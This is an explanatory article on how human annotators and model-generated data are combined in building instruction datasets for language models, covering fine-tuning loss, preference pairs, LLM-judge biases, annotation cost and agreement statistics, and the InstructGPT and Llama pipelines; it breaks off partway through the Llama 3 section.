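# Human annotators and instruction datasets for language models: effort, data quality and the comparison with synthetic data

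## What an instruction dataset is and where people do the work

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests, called instructions or prompts, each paired with a good answer, called the response. Developers use it to train a language model to do what people ask. When chat models were new, around 2022, people wrote most of the responses by hand. Other language models now generate most of them, and human annotators (the people who write, edit, rate or filter training data) work at chosen points in a largely automatic process. There is less agreement about which points those should be. Annotator time costs more than model-generated text, and the two also differ in ways other than price.

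### From continuing text to answering

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of text. The resulting pretrained, or "base", model holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it receives. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that a base model given a question about the capital of France may add the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of quiz questions is plausible text.

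Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to answer by continuing its training on instruction-response pairs. *FineInstructions* (2026) notes that these pairs contain far less text than the pretraining corpus. The model's behavior can change quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's textbook, a one-billion-parameter base model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps on No Robots, a dataset of human-written examples, it answers concisely and stops.

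The training objective is almost the same as in pretraining. For an instruction x and a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −[log P(y₁ | x; θ) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)]

summed over all the pairs in the dataset. Each P is the probability that the model assigns to the token that really comes next in the response, given the instruction and the part of the response before it. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimising the sum therefore means making the recorded response, token by token, the likely thing to say after that instruction. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of ways to select instruction data, give the same formula in more general notation.

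The instruction enters the formula only as context, so the model learns to reproduce the annotator's response, including any mistakes, but not to write instructions. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so the model learns a wrong date the same way it learns a right one. It also learns the form of a response as much as its content. Suppose half the annotators open with a greeting and half go straight to the answer, and nothing in the instructions predicts which. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each opening a probability of one half, so the model learns to be as inconsistent as the annotators were.

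The instructions determine which situations the model trains on. According to *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023), a system trained on many examples of one task can handle only new instances of that task, while a system trained on many different instructions can also handle tasks it has never seen.

### One example, from request to dataset

An invented example of an instruction is "My landlord is keeping my whole deposit over one scratch on the kitchen counter. Write a polite email asking for an itemised bill."

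An annotator can write an instruction from a brief such as "everyday correspondence", or a real user can type one into a chatbot. A program can also fill in a template, or a model can generate an instruction after seeing a few samples. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the field, requests from real users are more diverse and complex than those that researchers derive from standard language-processing tests.

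The next step is writing the answer. A person has to choose a tone, find out what a tenant can reasonably demand, and type perhaps 150 words. A model produces a draft in seconds. A third option is for a person to edit the model's draft. For example, if the draft says the landlord has fourteen days to reply, which is true only in some places, the annotator deletes that sentence.

The next step is to check the example. A reviewer can read the email against written guidelines, a simple rule can catch duplicates and empty responses, and another model can score the email against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A program can often test answers that involve code or arithmetic, but no such test exists for a polite email. The example then stays in the dataset, goes back for correction, or is removed.

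A person or a model can act at every one of these steps. Leaving the check aside, four main arrangements result:

- Human instruction, human response. Annotators write both sides. Dolly, which employees of the company Databricks wrote, and OpenAssistant, the work of an international crowd, are well-known open datasets of this kind.
- Human instruction, model response. ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, yielded such data: the users' questions with the model's answers.
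- Model draft, human edit. Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese dataset that began as machine translations of English instruction data, which hired annotators then corrected and reorganised. The instruction may come from either side. What defines the arrangement is that the annotator starts from existing text.
- Purely synthetic. A model generates the instruction and the response. Self-Instruct, an early method, starts from a small pool of human-written tasks and prompts a model for more.

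A model can also write the instructions while people write the responses, but responses take the longest to write, so this makes sense mainly where no model can answer well.

The term "synthetic" has broader and narrower uses. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, applies it to any training data that another AI model generated even in part, which would cover three of the four arrangements. "Purely synthetic" is narrower, but even that data usually involves some human work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the templates behind automatically built instructions usually have a human origin. The pipeline in *Grove MoE* (2025) began with one to two million examples from human annotation and open-source material. Models then generated new prompts and several candidate responses, rules filtered the reasoning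 problems, and a final model checked every response against a detailed rubric. The human work in such a pipeline comes at the start, where one person's hour can influence a great many examples.

Purely synthetic datasets can also be far larger than anyone would pay people to write. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training models to reason at length, has by Lambert's count 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or some 8,000 tokens per example. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert judges that synthetic generation has largely won out for instruction data, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He also judges that people remain essential at the frontier of what models can do and for establishing correct answers.

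### Writing an answer and choosing one

A demonstration is a response that a person writes to show the model what a good answer looks like. Annotators also produce preference pairs, each of which consists of two responses to the same instruction and a judgment of which is better. In the deposit case, the annotator would see two finished emails and compare them, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then usually reduce that judgment to A or B.

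Preference pairs are normally used in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), following the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. A demonstration gives the model a specific text to reproduce token by token, whereas a preference pair compares two whole responses and marks one as the kind to avoid. Choosing a response is far easier than writing one, which Lambert considers a core reason preference data works so well. But the preferred response may still be a bad one. Both emails may misstate the law, for example, even if the annotator picks the better of the two. Preference pairs also become less useful as models change. Lambert advises collecting them on responses from the model being trained or a close relative, because models differ in how they tend to respond, but this restriction doesn't apply to demonstrations.

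Several studies of annotators measure how they choose between responses, not how they write them, because agreement on choices is easy to count. Two annotators either pick the same email or they don't, while two emails written from scratch will almost never match word for word. These findings apply only partly to demonstrations, which annotators write themselves. Both tasks require understanding the request, but only writing requires the ability to produce the answer, and the time per item will be quite different.

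Developers can convert preference comparisons into SFT examples, and vice versa. If they discard the losing response, they can fine-tune on the winner as an ordinary SFT example. A model's draft and an annotator's corrected version form a preference pair, assuming the edit improved the draft.

### What "quality" refers to

Qin and colleagues found no unified way of measuring the quality of instruction data in the literature they surveyed, so it helps to separate the different things "quality" can mean.

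A response is correct if its statements are true and its reasoning is sound. It is helpful if it does what the user needed, within the limits the user set. An accurate explanation of tenancy law would be unhelpful to the tenant, who wanted an email. Both qualities can be judged one example at a time. Diversity of instructions and consistency of style are properties of the whole dataset. Diversity is how many topics, tasks, formats and levels of difficulty the requests cover. Consistency is how alike the responses are in form and in how predictable their content is.

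Having many people write a dataset can make it more diverse but less consistent. A hundred annotators from different trades will think of requests that no single person would, but they will also lay out their replies differently. A single model writing all the responses is likely to be more consistent but less diverse. One way to get some of both is to have people write the instructions and a model write the responses.

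Qin and colleagues add another property, importance, which is how much an example contributes to a particular model's performance. A flawless example of an easy request may add almost nothing if the model already handles such requests well.

The quality of an instruction dataset can be measured by inspecting the data or by training a model on it. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for comparing training datasets, does both. It inspects the data using specialised models that estimate properties such as difficulty, general language models that rate clarity and coherence, and simple rules such as counting tokens. It scores the instruction separately from the full pair, which is useful when different people, or a person and a model, wrote the instruction and the response. The platform's developers also fine-tune a fixed base model on each dataset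 alone, with settings held constant, and use the model's test scores as a measure of the dataset's value.

Inspecting the data takes few resources and can identify bad examples, but a high score only predicts that the data will be useful. Training a model on the data tests usefulness directly, but only for the base model and tests used, and it doesn't show which of 50,000 examples helped. The results are also misleading when test questions have leaked into the training data, and *OpenDataArena* traced such cases.

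### LLM judges and win rates

Open-ended requests like the deposit email have no answer key, so researchers compare responses. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so a language model, called an LLM judge, often makes them instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three set-ups: the judge picks the better of two responses or declares a tie, scores a single response, or grades using a reference solution. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

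The usual summary of pairwise judgments is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats a reference response. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 instructions. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, analyse, the judge gives a probability f that the tested model's response is better than the baseline's, and

win rate = 100 × the average of f over all instructions.

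A model compared with itself scores 50%. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a score, because 60% against a weak model can be a worse result than 30% against a strong one.

The length of a response also influences judges. Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the response, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both responses had been equally long. With that correction, the two win rates became 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models correlated more closely with one based on human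 votes (0.98, up from 0.94).

The biases have shifted as judges have changed. Position bias was a serious problem in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers and GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no position bias but a much stronger formatting bias. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, once in plain prose and once in Markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type). The share of verdicts for Markdown exceeded the share for prose by between 0.10 (GPT-4o) and 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On a small subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Length preference varied by judge, with Llama 3.3 clearly favouring longer answers and Claude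 Sonnet 4 slightly favouring shorter ones.

A model judge's biases can distort comparisons between human and synthetic data. Fine-tuned models copy the form of their training responses, and the RLHF Book observes that current models use Markdown and lists heavily. A model trained on such responses may beat one trained on people's plain paragraphs partly because the judge favours their layout. A judge may also favour responses from its own model family, which could give a synthetic dataset an advantage if that family generated it. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this but had too little data to be sure. Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers. A win rate between a human-written and a synthetic dataset is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers controlled for length and style, or also used tests with checkable answers.

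An annotator could spend an hour thinking up requests that no model would have produced, writing a few careful emails, correcting a larger number of drafts, or reading finished examples and discarding the bad ones. The money paid for that hour would also buy a great deal of model-generated text, which raises the question of what the annotator's extra hour adds.

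## The arithmetic of cost, agreement and review

An annotator's hour helps only if it produces examples worth keeping, so the price that matters is the price of an accepted example. If it costs w to write an example and r to review it, and reviewers accept a share a of what they read, then

cost per accepted example = (w + r) / a

because people have to write and review 1/a examples, on average, for each one that passes. With invented prices of $10 for writing and $2 for review, and 80% accepted, an accepted example costs $12 / 0.8 = $15.

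Without review, each example costs $10, but the fifth that are bad stay in the dataset. A budget of $15,000 then buys 1,200 good examples and 300 bad ones, instead of the 1,000 good ones it buys with review. Skipping review makes sense only if the 200 extra good examples help the model more than the 300 bad ones hurt it. Only training experiments can show whether they do, and the result will depend on what is wrong with the bad examples, since a clumsy opening line probably does less harm than a confident misstatement of tenancy law.

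Raising acceptance from 80% to 90% lowers the cost per accepted example to $13.33, while halving the price of review lowers it to $13.75. A developer could spend up to $1.50 per written example on training and clearer guidelines to get that improvement without raising the cost above the original $15. Repairing a rejected example is often cheaper than replacing it. A replacement costs $15, so any successful repair below that price saves money. At $4 per repair, the average cost is $10 + $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $12.80.

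Reviewers also make mistakes. If they let through one bad example in ten and reject one good example in twenty, they accept 78% of examples, the cost rises to $15.38, and about 2.6% of the accepted examples are bad.

### Reviewing a sample

Developers who can't review everything can inspect a random sample, but small samples give imprecise estimates. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated the margins of error for a batch of 1,000 items. If the true error rate is 5%, the margin is plus or minus 4 percentage points for a sample of 100 and 2.75 points for a sample of 200.

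They recommend acceptance sampling, a technique from manufacturing, when the developer only needs to decide whether to accept a batch. The developer sets an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how much risk of a wrong decision to tolerate either way. In the sequential version, reviewers check items one at a time and stop once the evidence is sufficient. In a test on news sentences with labelled names, which had an error rate of 6.4%, they set 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. Reviewers would have needed to read about 92 sentences on average, against at least 803 to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. The saving was smaller for film reviews, whose 2% error rate fell between the two thresholds. Reviewers would have needed to check about 462 items, against at least 992.

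The method assesses the batch as a whole but doesn't remove its errors. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one annotator has written fifty responses after misunderstanding the guidelines. Sampling separately from each annotator's work would catch such a misunderstanding sooner.

### Editing a draft or starting from nothing

Suppose writing a response from nothing takes W minutes. An annotator with a model's draft first spends R minutes reading and checking it. With probability p the draft is usable and needs E minutes of editing; otherwise the annotator discards it and writes from nothing after all. If the draft itself costs almost nothing, editing is cheaper when

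R + pE + (1 − p)W < W, which simplifies to p > R / (W − E).

The required share of usable drafts varies a lot with the task, as these invented cases show:

| Task | W (write) | R (check) | E (edit) | Usable drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite email | 20 min | 3 min | 5 min | over 20% |
| Legal summary with sources to look up | 40 min | 20 min | 10 min | over 67% |
| One-line factual answer | 3 min | 2 min | 0.5 min | over 80% |

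Drafts help most when a response is slow to write but quick to check. In their survey *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) make the related point that suggestions reduce workload only if they are accurate and people trust them. Better drafts raise p and lower E. An annotator who distrusts the model checks every sentence, which raises R.

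Too much trust also lowers R, but it reduces quality, which the inequality leaves out. If 80% of the email drafts are usable, the average time is 3 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 11 minutes, a saving of 9. Suppose that in one email out of ten the annotator overlooks a mistake they wouldn't have made when writing alone. The saving disappears if each such mistake does more damage than 90 minutes of work could repair.

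Having people review a model's output saves the most when the model is usually right and its answers can be checked at a glance. *From Automation to Collaboration* (Samu, Seum and Islam, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Weber and colleagues on labelling what users of a commercial language-understanding system wanted. People verified the model's labels and fully annotated only the wrong ones. This cut full annotation by up to 97% but reduced cost by less, nearly 60%, presumably because people still had to verify the labels. Labels are short, so these figures are weak evidence of what reviewing paragraphs would save.

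The times in the inequality also change during a session. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback...* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026), 136 people each checked up to 100 short video descriptions within 30 minutes. Each person used one method: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, correcting them, or writing freely. Yes/no answers were fastest, and marking was faster than either kind of typing. Free text had the highest quality score for the first three quarters of the session, partly because the scoring gave credit for accurate added details. In the last quarter, its score fell below those of marking and correcting, and the people using it worked faster. A falling time per item can mean fatigue or boredom rather than skill, so a twenty-minute pilot could overstate what annotators will deliver over a working day.

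### Several judges instead of one

Since any one reviewer can be wrong, developers often collect several verdicts on the same item and take the majority. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 94.2% for five reviewers and 96.7% for seven. If each verdict costs a hypothetical $2, going from one reviewer to three adds 9.6 percentage points of accuracy for $4 per item, and going from three to five adds 4.6 points for another $4.

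Independence is a strong assumption, because people who work from the same ambiguous guideline tend to misread it the same way. In a simple model, all the judges share a single verdict with probability ρ, and that verdict is right 80% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The accuracy of three judges is then 0.8ρ + 0.896(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, three judges reach 84.8% and five reach 87.1%. An unlimited number would reach only 90%, slightly above the 89.6% for three independent judges.

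Difficult items have a similar effect. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on easy items, which make up 70% of the total, and 45% of the time on hard ones. Average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of three is right only about 82% of the time, and five judges do no better. Voting makes the verdicts on easy items nearly perfect but those on hard items slightly worse, because each judge is usually wrong on the hard ones. The money for a fourth and fifth judge would be better spent on one person who knows tenancy law.

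Language models that act as judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five brought negligible benefit. A standard approximation for the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges count as 2.1 votes, and even the largest panel cannot exceed 2.5. Human panels may be more varied, but shared training and instructions make their members' errors more alike.

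### Agreement beyond chance

Developers usually don't know the right verdicts, so they can't measure accuracy directly. They measure inter-annotator agreement instead: how often annotators give the same judgment on the same item. Raw agreement, also known as percent agreement, is simply that share, and it is the kind of figure OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. It can look high by luck, as in this invented case of two reviewers who each read 100 responses:

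| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each accepts 80% of everything, so two people who accepted 80% at random, without reading a word, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

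A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If both reviewers had accepted half the responses and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. The same raw agreement can therefore produce quite different kappas, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all the data is good.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

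In the example, observed disagreement is 0.20. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of 200 would differ with probability 0.322, so alpha is 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it can handle more than two annotators, missing judgments and graded scales, where "A is much better" should count as closer to "A is slightly better" than to "B is much better". Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend alpha for almost all labelling tasks and advise against reporting raw agreement alone. Krippendorff treats values of 0.8 and above as reliable and those between 0.667 and 0.8 as supporting only tentative conclusions, though Klie and his co-authors consider all such cut-offs arbitrary.

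High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because reviewers who share a misreading agree perfectly on the wrong verdict. Such correlated errors raise the agreement score and make a majority vote less useful.

None of these measures fits free-written responses, because they all need a fixed set of possible answers. Two deposit emails can differ in every sentence and both be excellent. Their raw agreement would be zero, and there is no sensible way to estimate chance agreement. A textual similarity score wouldn't help much, because it would penalise a good email for differing from another good one. The Polish language-model project PLLuM decided against agreement scores altogether.

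A developer can still ask two reviewers whether each email is acceptable, or whether it meets each item of a rubric, and compute kappa on their answers. This kappa measures how consistently the reviewers judge the emails, not how consistently the annotators write them. It wouldn't show, for instance, that only half the annotators open with a greeting, unless the rubric mentions greetings.

### Sending the hard items to people

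Another way to save is triage, in which people label some items and a model labels the rest. The obvious method is active learning, which gives people the items from which the model would learn most. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) introduces SANT, which also accounts for the model's likely errors. A second, small network uses the items people have already labelled to estimate how likely the model is to mislabel each item. SANT multiplies this probability by an active-learning score and gives people the items with the highest products.

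SANT was tested on three labelling tasks, with humans labelling from 10% to 90% of the data. Compared with the best earlier semi-automatic method, it raised the accuracy of the model's labels by an average of 0.50 points for the sentiment of film reviews and 4.86 points for filling in missing relations between words. For tagging scientific papers, the gain was 4.54 points in how often a correct tag appeared among the top ten.

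With SANT, 71.8% of the model's labels were correct at a 50% budget on the word-relations task, compared with 55.9% when people labeled a random half. The experiment counted all human labels as correct, so accuracy across the whole dataset was about 86%, compared with 78%. Most of the gain came from predicting which items the model would mislabel. That component alone gave 71.6% accuracy on the model's share, compared with 65.4% for active learning alone, which selects the most useful items for training the model. At budgets of 10% and 20%, SANT had little or no advantage because it had few human labels from which to learn what the model gets wrong.

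The "expert" labels were existing answers that the program revealed on request, at the same cost for every item, and no experts took part. SANT is designed to send people the hard items, which in practice take longer and produce more mistakes. If a hard item takes twice as long as an average one, the same money covers half as many. Applying the method to instruction data would also require a way to decide whether a model's response is wrong, which is easy for a tag but much harder for an email.

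### Choosing which requests deserve an answer

When responses are the expensive part, a developer can collect a large pool of instructions and pay people to answer only the most useful ones. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, made the whole selection in one step, before anyone would have written a response. This avoids the repeated retraining of active learning. Their best method, facility location, chooses a set S of instructions that maximises

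Σᵢ max over j in S of wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between instructions i and j, based on the base model's internal representation of them. In other words, every instruction in the pool should have a close relative among the chosen ones. They drew from 99,000 examples in FLAN V2, a collection built largely from existing language-processing datasets, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023.

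Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, reran facility location on a similar pool of 90,000 and added a simpler method. Weighted task diversity gives each task, such as translation or summarisation, at least five examples if it has them. It then shares out the rest so that tasks on which the base model is less confident get more. Both teams tested their models on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks:

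| Training examples | MMLU, Bhatt and colleagues | MMLU, Arabelly and colleagues | BBH, Bhatt and colleagues | BBH, Arabelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 at random | 45.99 | 47.85 | 39.44 | 38.14 |
| 45,000 by facility location | 47.63 | 47.71 | 41.30 | 41.68 |
| 45,000 by weighted task diversity | – | 48.46 | – | 40.86 |
| 90,000 | 47.76 | 48.94 | 40.49 | 40.02 |

In the first experiment, 45,000 well-chosen instructions did about as well as 90,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claimed 50% saving. In the rerun, the chosen instructions no longer beat random ones on MMLU but still did on BBH, where scores are noisy. Choosing the instructions the model was least certain about, a popular method, mostly failed to beat random choice in the first experiment. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that such methods select many near-duplicates.

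Weighted task diversity looks better on MMLU, where a model trained on 20,000 examples chosen this way scored 47.88, level with one trained on 45,000 random examples. The claimed savings of up to 80% come from Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees. Training on 3,000 chosen Dolly examples gave an MMLU score of 39.74, while training on all 13,500 gave only 35.33. Because adding the rest of the dataset lowered the score, the result may reflect a mismatch between Dolly and the test more than a general saving. On BBH, models trained on Dolly also got worse as the number of examples grew, even with random selection.

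As with SANT, nobody wrote new responses for these experiments. The researchers hid existing responses and counted instructions, not hours. For Dolly, weighted task diversity favoured open questions and brainstorming over classification and summarisation, and these tasks will take people different amounts of time. If the chosen instructions took 50% longer to answer, halving the number of instructions would save only a quarter of the cost. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed accurate responses, which paid crowd workers may not provide.

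### What dataset builders report doing

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 298 of which had people label or write the data. They judged quality management excellent in about 25% of those papers, sufficient in about 45% and subpar in about 30%. Papers rated subpar often described their annotation process briefly or not at all.

Of the papers with human annotation, 41% reported a separate validation step, 22% a pilot study, and 18% training for annotators. Agreement was the most common check, at 52%, but over half of the reported scores were not interpreted, and none had a confidence interval. Values of alpha above 0.8 were rare. Papers most often combined several people's labels for the same item by simple majority vote, and only two weighted annotators by their estimated reliability.

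Only 18% of the papers gave an error rate, and the median rate was 6%. The median sample behind these rates was 200 items, while Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych recommend at least 500. They cite TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, whose creators estimated an error rate of 6.7% from a sample of 300. A later team checked the whole dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%. A larger sample might not have closed the gap, because the margin of error for 300 items is only about 3 points. More likely, the two groups counted different things as errors, or the first group missed many errors.

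The survey probably makes practice look better than it is, since it covers popular datasets from leading conferences. But it counts only what papers mention, so some teams may have run pilots and trained annotators without saying so. One author did all the reading and rating, which took over 100 hours, so the ratings have no agreement score. Most of the datasets consist of labels, not written responses. People only wrote text in 81 of the 298 papers, and both wrote and labelled in another 56.

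## Records from company pipelines: from writing answers to choosing and editing them

Companies that build chat models have paid people to write whole answers, and some describe that work in technical reports. In 2022, annotators wrote requests and answers from scratch and also ranked model responses. By 2024, they mostly compared and corrected text that models had written. In several reports from 2025 and 2026, models also do much of the comparing and correcting.

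### InstructGPT, 2022: contractors as authors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but treated both as soft cut-offs.

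OpenAI had few realistic requests to start from, since customers of the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. The contractors therefore wrote three kinds of prompt:

- Plain: any task they could think of, as long as the tasks were varied.
- Few-shot: an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and the right labels.
- User-based: a request that matched a use people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

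Once customers could try an early InstructGPT model, they supplied requests themselves. This changed the contractors' work within a single project, as the sizes of the three training sets show:

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors did with each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote a response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 model responses |
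| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A reward model is trained on people's preferences to score any response. Ranking suits this training because one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The contractors invented fewer requests than the total of about 13,000 SFT prompts suggests, because OpenAI made several training examples from each few-shot instruction. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts, perhaps a fifth of the length of the deposit email, and 88 for customers' prompts. Including the validation set, the human-written answers total about 620,000 tokens. OpenThoughts 3, the synthetic dataset from 2025, has some 16,000 times as many.

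OpenAI kept its team of contractors small so that researchers could stay in close contact with them. The researchers trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task, revised them as problems came up, and answered questions in a shared chat room. The instructions probably had unintended effects on the model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when answering simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

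When ranking responses, the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so these figures don't show that screening made rankings more consistent. If every comparison had a winner and each response was equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50%, and 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. Most comparisons had only one annotator "for cost reasons", which ruled out majority votes.

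OpenAI also compared its data with two much larger collections, FLAN and T0, which consist of existing language-processing datasets with instructions added. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The baseline was GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN model had a win rate of 29.8% against this baseline and the T0 model 26.8%, so the smaller, commissioned dataset produced the better model. The finished InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time, but it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the SFT data.

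Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that it is difficult for public datasets to cover the variety of real users' requests.

Both explanations concern the instructions more than the responses. The test also favoured OpenAI's data, because the test prompts came from the same service as some of the training prompts (though from different customers) and OpenAI's contractors judged the outputs. The comparison is good evidence that training requests should resemble real use, but it doesn't show whether people or models should write the responses, since nobody tried model-written ones.

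### Llama 2, 2023: the model catches up with its annotators

A year later, Meta bought about twice as many written examples. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that they began with public instruction data but found that much of the third-party data lacked diversity and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples and had annotators from outside vendors write new requests and answers. Results "notably improved", and they stopped at 27,540 annotations. They noted a similarity to LIMA, a training experiment from the same year with a small, carefully chosen dataset.

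Touvron and colleagues give no scores for the switch, which changed several things at once. The new examples were fewer, had different authors, topics and formats, and had passed a stricter review. Any of these differences could explain the improvement. They also found that data from different vendors led to "markedly different" model performance, so human-written data varies widely in quality even when one company commissions all of it.

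To control quality, Meta gave would-be annotators up to four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. To pass the last, they had to answer at least six of 18 prompts and get an average score above 4. Experienced content managers then reviewed the finished work. They approved what met the guidelines, fixed small problems of grammar, structure or style themselves, and sent anything that needed major changes back with feedback.

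The researchers then compared human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, and they decided to put more of the annotation effort into preferences.

This check was informal. Meta reported the result as "often" rather than as a percentage, and a percentage from a sample of 180 would have had a margin of error of up to 7 points. More importantly, the model had learned from the annotators' answers before it matched them. The check suggests that more answers of the same kind would have added little, but it doesn't suggest that Meta could have done without the first 27,540.

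Touvron and colleagues also give a more general argument for having annotators compare answers instead of writing them. Annotators differ a lot in how they write, and a model trained on their answers learns the poor ones along with the good ones. They add that the best annotators' writing ability limits the model's performance. People judge answers more consistently than they write them, and they can recognise a good answer they couldn't have written.

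The first part of the argument follows from the SFT objective, but the ceiling is less certain, because a model could learn to write like the best annotators on each topic, which no single annotator could do. Touvron and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would have meant spending the same money on more written answers in one run and on comparisons in another.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written example. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model, chose one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta asked annotators to choose between two responses instead of ranking more because this let it collect more varied prompts. New batches came in every week, since a reward model becomes less accurate as the chat model's responses change.

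The move to comparisons probably didn't reduce Meta's total spending on annotators. Even if a comparison cost only a tenth as much as a written answer, 1.4 million of them would cost about five times as much as the 27,540 answers. Meta used the comparisons to train a reward model, which kept improving as the data grew and showed no sign of levelling off. On Meta's helpfulness test, the model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the pairs where one response was significantly better, but still on only 54.7% of the pairs where the difference was negligible.

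### Llama 3, 2024: people write the request and a model writes the answer

With Llama 3, Meta made this division of labour routine. It repeated the following cycle six times:

1. An annotator writes a request, often as part of a longer conversation, and two different models respond.
2. The annotator picks the better response and rates how much better it is on a four-point scale.
3. For some requests, the annotator improves the chosen response, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. This gives three ranked versions: edited, chosen and rejected.
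4. Meta trains a reward model on the rankings, leaving out pairs that were too close.
5. The latest chat model generates between 10 and 30 new responses to each annotator's request. The reward model scores them and keeps the best one, a procedure called rejection sampling.
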